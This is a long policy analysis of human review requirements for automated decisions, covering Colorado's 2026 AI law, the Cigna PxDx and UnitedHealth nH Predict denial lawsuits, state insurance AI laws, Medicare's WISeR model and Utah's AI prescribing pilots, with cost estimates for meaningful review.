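In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The law let a person appeal an adverse decision, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". A company could deny an appeal that wasn't in the person's best interest, for example because a delay might endanger their life.

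This waiver gave companies little room to argue that review cost too much. A loan officer can read an application and some bank statements whether the work costs $2 or $2,000. A person could still check whether the data were correct and belonged to the right applicant, even if, as a company might have argued, no one could follow software that weighs thousands of signals.

A bill that failed in the Colorado General Assembly in 2025, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have narrowed the right to appeal. It kept the words "if technically feasible" but would have excluded "competitive" decisions and "time-limited" ones. A decision was competitive if choosing one person necessarily meant turning down another, as when an employer fills its last opening. It was time-limited if the opportunity had an end date set before the decision process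 began.

The exclusion for competitive decisions is partly sensible, because an employer that has filled its only vacancy can't give the job to a second person. But an appeal could still correct the applicant's record before she applies again. The exclusion for time-limited decisions would have been easier to abuse. An employer that put a closing date on every job advertisement, or a lender that ran every offer as a 30-day promotion, could have argued that none of its decisions were open to appeal.

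The bill also allowed appeals only over incorrect personal data or unlawful information or inferences, and only when software had decided without meaningful human involvement. It would have exempted most uses of software to hire outside candidates, as well as many companies with fewer than 500 employees, a limit that would have fallen to 100 by April 2029. It isn't clear who asked for each change, but employers had the most to gain.

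The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the 2024 act, contains none of these limits on appeals but has a different waiver.

| | 2024 law | Failed 2025 bill, as introduced | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's role in the decision | Made it or was a substantial factor | Made it or was the main basis, without meaningful human involvement | More than a minimal factor, and affected the outcome |
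| Decisions open to human review | Adverse decisions | Adverse decisions based on wrong data or unlawful information, unless competitive or time-limited | Adverse outcomes |
| Waiver | "If technically feasible" | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Standard for the review | None stated | None stated | Trained reviewer with authority, who considers primary evidence and doesn't default to the software's output |

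The standard in the last row is a gain for applicants. Under the 2024 law, a company could have claimed that an employee who clicked "confirm" had done a human review. Now the reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the software is for, its limits and the main factors behind its output. As written, Colorado's law now requires a better review but lets companies argue that they can't reasonably afford it.

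### xAI's lawsuit and the pressure to replace the law

*Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about the cost to companies. Many people in the technology industry said companies would avoid doing business in Colorado because of the 2024 law. Polis had called a special session in 2025 partly to consider changes, but the legislature didn't agree on a replacement.

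In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The suit mainly targeted the law's provisions on algorithmic discrimination. It claimed that parts of the law violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law was due to take effect on 30 June, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

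The legislature passed SB 26-189 about two weeks after the court order, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit may have hurried the agreement, but legislators had been trying to change the law for much longer. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor, as saying the bill protects consumers and "is reasonable for businesses to comply with".

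Companies probably saved more from the legislature's deletions than from the new waiver. According to EPIC, the legislature deleted the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies had to do much of that work before they received any complaints, whereas they pay for human review only when someone asks for it. No public document identifies who proposed the words "commercially reasonable", but they address the complaint about cost directly, which "technically feasible" did not.

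### Who is exempt in Colorado

SB 26-189 leaves out many of the companies that make automated decisions. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms are treated as complying with this one in their insurance business. The act mostly exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers and hospitals, except when they make decisions about employment. This exemption doesn't cover out-of-state health-care providers. A hospital that uses software to decide who gets financial assistance must tell patients how to request human review "where applicable".

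The act also excludes content moderation, advertising and fraud prevention. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records and complaints instead of setting up a separate review. The right to human review therefore matters mainly to people who want a loan, a job, a home or a public benefit.

EPIC objects that the exemptions cover many of the industries likely to use this software, and that people can't sue under the act when a company violates their rights. The exemption for insurers has some justification, because they are already subject to rules on unfair discrimination by algorithms. But those rules don't necessarily let a customer appeal to a person.

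For companies that aren't exempt, Colorado's law covers more decisions than California's. If a lender's software gives an application a middling score and a loan officer reads the file before refusing it, the officer's work can take the decision outside California's ADMT rules. Under Colorado's law, the score has probably still influenced the result, so the applicant can ask for a second person to review the decision.

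### The attorney general's rules

The act told Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His first version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on 11 August. Under it, the reviewer would have to be, where feasible, someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The company would have to train the reviewer in the subject, protect them from retaliation and keep senior managers from influencing the result. It could not use automated decision-making technology to assist in the review.

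These conditions make the review more expensive. A large bank can set up a separate appeals team, but a lender with one loan officer and an owner might have to pay an outsider or rely on the words "where feasible". Despite the ban on using ADMT, a reviewer can probably still use software that only summarises or translates documents, because the act doesn't count such tools as ADMT.

The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In its comments for the hearing, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the human review rule was still too prescriptive, because the act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. That summary omits the act's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default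 to the software's output.

Crenshaw argued more convincingly that the October draft's test for whether software influenced a decision removes the incentive to use human reviewers. The draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker saw the software's output and the outcome was consistent with it. Suppose software recommends 100 refusals, 95 of them correctly, and a careful officer studies every file, upholds those 95 and reverses the other five. The presumption would apply to all 95 refusals, even if the officer would have reached the same result without the software.

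But an officer who approved all 100 refusals without examining them would also agree with the software every time. Agreement alone doesn't show whether an officer reviewed the cases, so it is reasonable to ask the company for evidence of what its officer examined. The draft lets a company rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

Lenders and securities firms also asked for narrower coverage. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, argued that high-volume lenders often decide by fixed policy, such as a minimum credit score or a rule against recent bankruptcies, without a person studying each case. The October draft recognises consistently applied cut-offs as grounds for rebutting the presumption. That makes sense if the cut-off decided the case, but it could deny a review to someone whose credit file wrongly shows a bankruptcy.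 SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked that software that picks out accounts or applications for human review not count as influencing the decision.

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pushed in the other direction and asked for stronger rules.

Neither side had an official estimate of the rules' cost. According to Crenshaw, the department provided no quantitative analysis of companies' compliance costs. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says that anyone had five days from the proposed rules' publication to request a cost-benefit analysis. California's experience suggests that even an official analysis might have left out the cost of human reviewers.

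### A $20 review of a $200 decision

SB 26-189 doesn't define "commercially reasonable". Suppose a lender's software refuses someone $200 of credit, and a proper review would cost $20. Whether the review is commercially reasonable depends on what the lender compares the $20 with. The table assumes that the lender earns $10 on such a loan, 2% of all decisions go to review, and reviewers correct 20 errors in every 100 appeals, as in the earlier appeals example. It also assumes that each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $200. All the results are calculated from these assumptions.

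| What the lender compares | Calculation | Does the review look reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one review and the amount of credit | $20 ÷ $200 = 10% | Doubtful |
| Cost of one review and the profit on one loan | $20 ÷ $10 = 200% | No |
| Cost spread over all decisions and the amount of credit | $0.40 ÷ $200 = 0.2% | Yes |
| Cost of one review and the average loss it prevents | $20 against 0.20 × $200 = $40 | Yes |

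It seems more natural to judge the cost of review across all of a lender's decisions than on a single case, because the act requires an *opportunity* for review, which a lender offers to everyone it refuses. On that basis the review costs 40 cents per decision, or 4% of the assumed $10 profit. A lender that wants to avoid reviews will point out that it would lose money on a single reviewed case, but companies routinely lose money on individual complaints and refunds and recover it from their other customers.

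The answer could change if many more people requested a review. If every refused applicant did, the cost would be $8 per decision, which would take most of the profit. The words "to the extent" might then allow the lender to offer a shorter review or limit repeated requests, instead of refusing every request.

A higher standard of review also gives companies a better argument for refusing it. If the attorney general's conditions mean a manager has to spend two hours on each case at $121.48 an hour, the rate in Encina's estimate for SB 7, the review costs $243, more than the credit at stake. If the same 2% of decisions are reviewed, the cost averages $4.86 across all decisions, almost half the lender's profit.

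The August draft sets out factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable. *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reports that the draft contains a presumption in favour of review when a company severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. This usefully corrects the sums in the table, because the amount of money can be a poor measure of the harm. A tenant may lose her only chance of an apartment over a $200 increase in the security deposit, while being refused a $200 loan for a television may do the applicant very little harm.

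The same draft uses the phrase "commercially reasonable" for checking the identity of people who make requests. In that context, a company weighs its costs against the possible harm to the person, and following usual industry practice will probably be enough. Industry practice would be a risky guide for human review, because if most lenders decided that reviewing small loans was unreasonable, each could cite the others to justify not doing it.

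### No delay so far

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compared the two states' duties on 20 November, when both sets were still due to start on 1 January 2027. Technology and banking groups had asked Colorado for more time. Crenshaw wanted companies to have at least 12 months after the final rules appear, or staggered start dates with human review among the first duties to apply. The department kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

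ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives Colorado's maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, the price of a thousand $20 reviews. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. A company that wrongly refuses someone a review may therefore be able to avoid a penalty by providing the $20 review after the attorney general writes to it.

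## Health insurance: doctors who sign off denials

Health insurers needed a person to approve some denials long before legislators began writing AI laws. In many US states, only a doctor or another qualified clinician may deny a claim on medical grounds. These clinicians are expensive and insurers process millions of claims, so insurers have a strong reason to keep each review short.

After a patient has a test, the medical practice sends the insurer a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the insurer's policy covers that procedure for that diagnosis. If it does, the software approves payment. If not, it flags the claim as not "medically necessary", meaning the test wasn't appropriate for the patient's condition.

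A clerk can refuse a claim because the patient's cover had lapsed. To refuse a claim as medically unnecessary, the insurer has to disagree with the doctor who ordered the test, and it can learn little about that doctor's reasons from a pair of codes. Regulators therefore expect the insurer's doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgement, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The insurer's doctor signs before the refusal takes effect, so this is prior review, even if the patient had the test weeks earlier.

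### 300,000 denials in two months

Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to match procedure codes with diagnosis codes, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported. Mismatched claims went to Cigna's medical directors, who signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said, which would be 0.2 seconds per claim.

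Three medical directors accounted for about 264,000 denials in those two months. The busiest signed 121,000, which at 1.2 seconds each is about 40 hours' work. At five minutes each, they would have taken one person working full time almost five years.

The figures come from an internal spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors, speaking anonymously, told ProPublica that the spreadsheet's PxDx column counted denials. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

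Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, was more open about its purpose. An ordinary denial passes through data entry, a nurse and a medical director, and former executives said it could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore simply paid many small claims. PxDx made them cheap to deny. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to PxDx a nerve test it had been paying for without review. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that this would create "a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

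Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the people refused. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

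### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. The company made these points:

- The software pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and PxDx denials are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
- It covers about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test.
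- The check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The practice can appeal, or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically.
- Most patients pay nothing extra, because a practice in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for the refused service.
- The system sorts codes and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. Medicare and other insurers use similar processes, and Cigna's medical directors, unlike Medicare, will discuss a refusal with the treating doctor.
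- Savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and their members. Medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna has also disputed the 1.2-second figure in court, calling it inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which each side summarised its case. The company argued that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

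Some of this is persuasive. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, Cigna paid about 4.7 million others through PxDx in the same two months without making anyone wait for a doctor's review. When the only mistake is a wrong code, resubmitting the claim fixes it for almost nothing.

But whether PxDx is an "algorithm" makes little difference, because a fixed list of codes can settle a claim as completely as a neural network can. Cigna (2025) admitted in its formal answer to a lawsuit that it used PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary. The company did not give a different figure for the time per claim. The comparison with Medicare is also disputed. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded payments but doesn't reject them on medical grounds.

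Who saves money when a claim is denied depends on the type of plan. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan, so the employer keeps the money from a denied claim. The insurer still pays its own doctors, so it has a reason to hurry them even if it gains nothing from the denial itself. Muney was certain that the PxDx method had improved profits.

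### What the missing minutes cost

The median American physician earned at least $239,200 a year in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is at least $115 an hour, or $161 as a loaded wage at the usual multiplier of 1.4. The bureau has no separate figure for insurers' reviewers. A medical director on $300,000 would cost about a quarter more.

All the costs in the table are calculated from that wage.

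| Time per denial | Cost per review | Doctors' hours for 300,000 denials | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | $0.05 | 100 | $16,100 |
| 5 minutes | $13.42 | 25,000 | $4.0 million |
| 15 minutes | $40.25 | 75,000 | $12.1 million |

Spending five minutes reviewing each denial would have required roughly 72 full-time doctors over the two months and cost Cigna about $4 million more in doctors' time. Fifteen-minute reviews would have required roughly 216 doctors and cost about $12 million more.

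The denied claims were worth more than the doctors' time. Former employees told ProPublica that the tests on the list typically cost a few hundred dollars, but Cigna's projection for the nerve test works out to $135 per denial ($2.4 million ÷ 17,800). At that rate, 300,000 claims would total about $40 million, compared with $105 million at $350 each, the price of van Terheyden's blood test. The lower figure is probably safer, since insurers usually pay less than the billed price.

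Cigna could apparently have afforded a real review. If doctors had spent fifteen minutes on each claim and approved a fifth of them (a hypothetical share), Cigna and its clients would have paid $12.1 million for the doctors and $8.1 million for the approved claims. That is still $20 million less than they would have spent if Cigna had paid every claim.

Muney objected that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. The cost of the doctors' time alone doesn't support this, but the full cost of an ordinary denial might. If entering, screening and reviewing a claim costs $200, a figure within the former executives' range, then 300,000 ordinary denials would cost $60 million, more than the claims were worth. At that cost, Cigna would have saved money by paying the claims, as it used to. So without PxDx, Cigna might have paid many of the claims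 it denied instead of reviewing them more carefully.

A doctor's review of a $135 claim isn't clearly worth the cost either. Under the break-even rule, a fifteen-minute review is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 30 wrongful denials in every hundred claims reviewed ($40.25 ÷ $135), and a five-minute review only if it corrects at least ten. If the software makes fewer errors than that, leaving the flagged claims to appeal review would be cheaper.

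Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, described the reasoning: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Spending fifteen minutes of a doctor's time on each of the expected 15,000 appeals would cost about $604,000, a twentieth of the cost of spending the same time on every denial.

### The PxDx lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in several courts, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* counted four suits. In the California case, Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide on medical necessity, because a medical director signed each denial. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*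 (2025). He found that the plan's wording plainly required a medical director to be more than someone who "pushes the button" after software has decided.

He also let the patients rely on a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request can't even oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he didn't decide how long Cigna's doctors actually took.

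Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. He also found that PxDx hadn't handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna sends a distinctive letter after every PxDx denial and those three had never received one.

One of the three remaining plaintiffs left in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. Later that month both sides asked for more time. Under their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the patients would ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and Cigna would answer in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are giving evidence once for this case and a similar one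 in Connecticut. If the case reaches trial, the time stamps in those documents may settle the argument about the 1.2 seconds.

### nH Predict: when the claim is worth thousands

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a class action over nH Predict, software that its subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients in the case were in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older people. The families who sued allege that UnitedHealth used the software's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

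UnitedHealth says its medical directors, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions. It has called the families' questions about the software's designers a "faulty premise". A judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company broke its contracts, because its plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The case therefore depends on much the same promise as the Cigna case.

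*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors, what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to reveal the source code. The magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began to use naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the families' account, but UnitedHealth may have changed other policies in the same years.

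Reviewers' pay can't be the main reason an insurer would skip careful review. Suppose a nursing facility costs $500 a day, an invented but plausible price. The insurer saves $3,500 if it stops paying a week early, while half an hour of a doctor's time costs $80.50. The insurer might be more tempted to skip the review because the doctor could disagree with the software. The patient stands to lose the same $3,500, so the review is worth its cost if it prevents one wrongful cut-off in every 43 reviews.

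The families also argue, in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that every member overpaid, because part of the premium paid for a review by clinicians that members didn't get. On this theory, UnitedHealth owes something even to members whose claims it paid.

UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. Under this doctrine, courts generally won't second-guess a price a company has filed with a regulator. The families objected that UnitedHealth had raised it more than a year too late. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add the defence, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. The ruling settled only whether UnitedHealth may raise the defence, and the court hasn't yet decided whether nH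 Predict replaced the doctors.

### New state laws, same stopwatch problem

California's old rule required a clinician to make the decision, and Cigna said in its defence that a clinician had done so. Since 2024, several states have passed laws aimed at the software.

| State | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed clinician must decide after considering the patient's own history and circumstances |
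| Texas (SB 815) | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland (HB 820) | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement |

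Arizona's law addresses the PxDx method most directly because it requires individual review, which a doctor who signs fifty denials with one click hasn't done. Nebraska's law is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an insurer can argue that a doctor's signature is a second basis for the decision.

None of the five laws sets a minimum time per case, but a regulator could still catch the worst offenders by dividing doctors' working hours by the number of denials they sign. Ten medical directors working full time have about 1,733 hours a month between them. If they sign 150,000 denials in that month, they can't have spent more than 42 seconds on each on average, even if they did nothing else. Insurers already have the numbers. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

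For the insurer, the extra cost depends on how many claims its software flags. If it flags 6%, as Cigna's figures imply, a five-minute review of each flagged claim adds 81 cents per claim processed ($13.42 × 0.06), and a fifteen-minute review adds $2.42. Insurers object that such costs end up in premiums, and Muney likewise complained that manual review "adds administrative expense to medicine". It does, but on these figures the expense is small beside a typical medical bill, and an insurer can reduce it by paying small claims without contesting them.

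The state laws also don't cover many patients. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating plans in which the employer pays the medical bills itself, and those plans cover well over half of American workers with insurance through their job. Medicare Advantage also follows federal rules, which since 2024 have required insurers to base decisions on each patient's individual circumstances. An algorithm may assist with that judgement but can't replace it.

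### Reviewers paid from the savings

Medicare is testing a system that gives reviewers a direct interest in refusing requests. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model began in January 2026 and is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies check requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or overuse, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Doctors can ask for approval in advance (prior authorization) or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

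The companies may use AI to assess a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse it. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work.

Suppose the company receives 10% of the cost of each procedure it refuses, and a procedure costs $10,000. The company earns $1,000 if the refusal stands and nothing if it approves the procedure. A half-hour review by a clinician costs $80.50, so one refusal pays for twelve reviews. The company therefore has little reason to rush, unlike a lender checking a $200 loan, but it has a good reason to prefer clinicians who refuse. Even if a reviewer reads every page, understands the software and has full authority to overrule it, her employer still earns $1,000 less each time she overturns a refusal.

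Penalties can correct this if they are large enough. Let *S* be the company's share of the saving, *p* the chance that someone reverses a wrongful refusal, and *F* the penalty for a reversal. A wrongful refusal earns the company (1 − *p*)*S* on average and costs it *pF*, so it loses money only if

*F* > *S*(1 − *p*) / *p*

With a $1,000 share and a one-in-ten chance of reversal, the penalty has to exceed $9,000. That chance is plausible. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage's prior-authorization denials in 2023 and that insurers reversed 81.7% of those. Just under 10% of all denials were therefore reversed, though some of the others were correct. WISeR also lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which should raise *p* and so reduce the penalty needed.

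Paying a flat fee per review would remove the reward for refusing, but it would again reward rushing. Medicare could pay the flat fee and have other clinicians recheck a sample of decisions, including approvals. It would pay twice for the sampled reviews, but at $80.50 each, a dozen rechecks would cost less than one $1,000 share.

### What a denial costs everyone else

KFF found that people with plans bought through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that patients appealed.

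Giving up can be sensible when the bill is small. Two hours spent on an appeal cost about $66 at the average wage, so the appeal is worth that time if the chance of winning is at least 19% for a $350 bill, or 49% for a $135 bill. Few patients could know their odds in advance. Van Terheyden needed seven months even with his medical training.

If only 5% of the 300,000 PxDx denials led to an appeal, about $38 million in claims went unchallenged (285,000 × $135), apart from any that practices resubmitted with a new code. Some of those tests were surely unnecessary, and an insurer has a legitimate reason not to pay for them. But the tests had already been done, and Cigna pointed out that a practice in its network shouldn't bill the patient for them. If the practice didn't, it lost the money.

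Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, was more concerned about the patients. According to ProPublica, she wrote to Cigna that about 80% of its appealed denials of prior authorization were overturned, and that if PxDx denials were similar, policyholders were paying for care that their plans should have covered. The comparison is loose, because people tend to appeal the denials that look most wrong and because PxDx handles cheaper and simpler services.

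Medical practices make the same calculation as patients, many times a week. In a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and campaigns against prior authorization, physicians reported that they and their staff spent 13 hours a week on 39 requests per physician. That is 20 minutes per request. At the average loaded wage, each request costs $15.32, or about $600 a week per physician. When a doctor does the work, the same 20 minutes costs $54.

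Contesting a denial takes longer than issuing one. Premier, a company that works for hospitals and so has an interest in a high figure, estimated that providers spent $57.23 per claim on fighting denials in 2023. At that cost, a practice would lose money on average by appealing a $135 denial unless its chance of success was above 42%. The estimate is more than a thousand times the five cents' worth of time the insurer's doctor spent on the refusal, and the gap persists even if the insurer later spends fifteen minutes on the few appeals it receives.

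An insurer can also pay part of a claim instead of denying it. In its *Letter to Cigna on Evaluation and Management Claim Review program* (2025), the AMA objected to Cigna's policy of automatically paying a lower rate for some doctors' visits, based on diagnosis codes or other claims data, without a complete review of the medical record. The new state laws on refusing care as medically unnecessary probably don't require a clinician to review these cuts, because Cigna still pays for the visit. If the cut is $50, a practice that spends $57 to contest it loses money even if it wins.

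## Medical care: prescriptions, mammograms and drafted messages

Software in clinics and hospitals increasingly proposes care, and a clinician approves the prescription, reads the scan or sends the message. The clinician's time costs about as much as that of the doctors insurers pay to sign refusals, but an error the clinician misses can injure the patient.

### Utah's pilots: from every prescription to one in ten

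Utah lets companies test AI under agreements that temporarily suspend some state rules. Under one of these agreements, Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, from allergy tablets to blood thinners. The patient proves her identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. If the AI approves the renewal, the prescription goes to her pharmacy. She pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

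In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began issuing *first* prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla charges from $4.99 a month.

Both companies start by reviewing every prescription beforehand, then have a physician check every one afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Neither has published how long a check takes, so all the costs in the table are calculated from an assumed five minutes per check, at the loaded wage of $161 an hour used earlier for insurers' doctors. Doctronic's stages come from its contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*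 (2026).

| Stage | Nolla, acne | Physician cost per prescription | Doctronic, renewals | Physician cost per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before issue | First 100 patients | $13.42 (one physician) or $26.83 (two) | First 250 patients | $13.42 |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | $13.42 | Next 1,000 patients | $13.42 |
| Sample | 10% | $1.34 | 5–10% a month | $0.67–$1.34 |

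Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. According to the company's description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, and a physician later checks 10% a month. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician at the start and a weekly sample at the end.

Moving from the first stage to the second spares the patient a wait, but it saves the company money only if the company also drops a second physician. Almost all the savings come from the last step, which cuts the cost by $12.08 per prescription.

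These sums are small for a company. Even with two physicians reviewing at the start, Nolla would spend about $8,050 on reviewing one prescription for each of its first 500 patients (100 × $26.83 + 400 × $13.42). Doctronic may have to spend more than its contract suggests. The contract counts the first 250 patients, but Dinsmore and others describe 250 reviews for each class of medicine. If that means each of the nine classes listed in the contract, the first stage needs 2,250 reviews and costs about $30,000 instead of $3,354.

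Doctronic's $4 renewal fee doesn't cover a careful review. At $161 an hour, it pays for 89 seconds of a physician's time, so Doctronic loses at least $9.42 on each renewal a physician checks for five minutes. Checking 10% of renewals would use only a third of the fees.

Renewals that the AI declines could cost Doctronic more than the sample. In the first five months the AI declined 28% of cases. If each declined case takes a physician five minutes, that adds $3.76 per request, nearly the whole fee. A patient whose prescription the AI finds ineligible can also get a free video consultation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's contract lists the usual price as $39. If every patient the AI declined accepted, Doctronic would give away $10.92 worth of visits per request (28% × $39).

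### What a company has to show before the next stage

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla, which has an interest in the outcome, says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations.

A hundred patients are too few to prove that the system is safe. Even if none of them suffers serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of patients. After 500 patients without serious harm, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, since serious harm is unlikely.

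A worse flaw in the agreement test is that a physician who approved every prescription without checking it would produce 100% agreement, and her employer could then move to the stage where it needs a tenth of her time. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. He may be conscientious, but the state would learn more from reviewers Nolla doesn't pay.

Doctronic's contract lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months, which come from Doctronic's own physicians:

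- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.
- Where the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called it overly cautious the other 31%.

Doctronic would fail Nolla's test on the 91% figure and pass on the 97% figure, and neither figure is obviously right. The second physician accepted six of every nine recommendations that the first questioned. Many of the first physician's overrides may have been unnecessary, or the second physician may have been too lenient.

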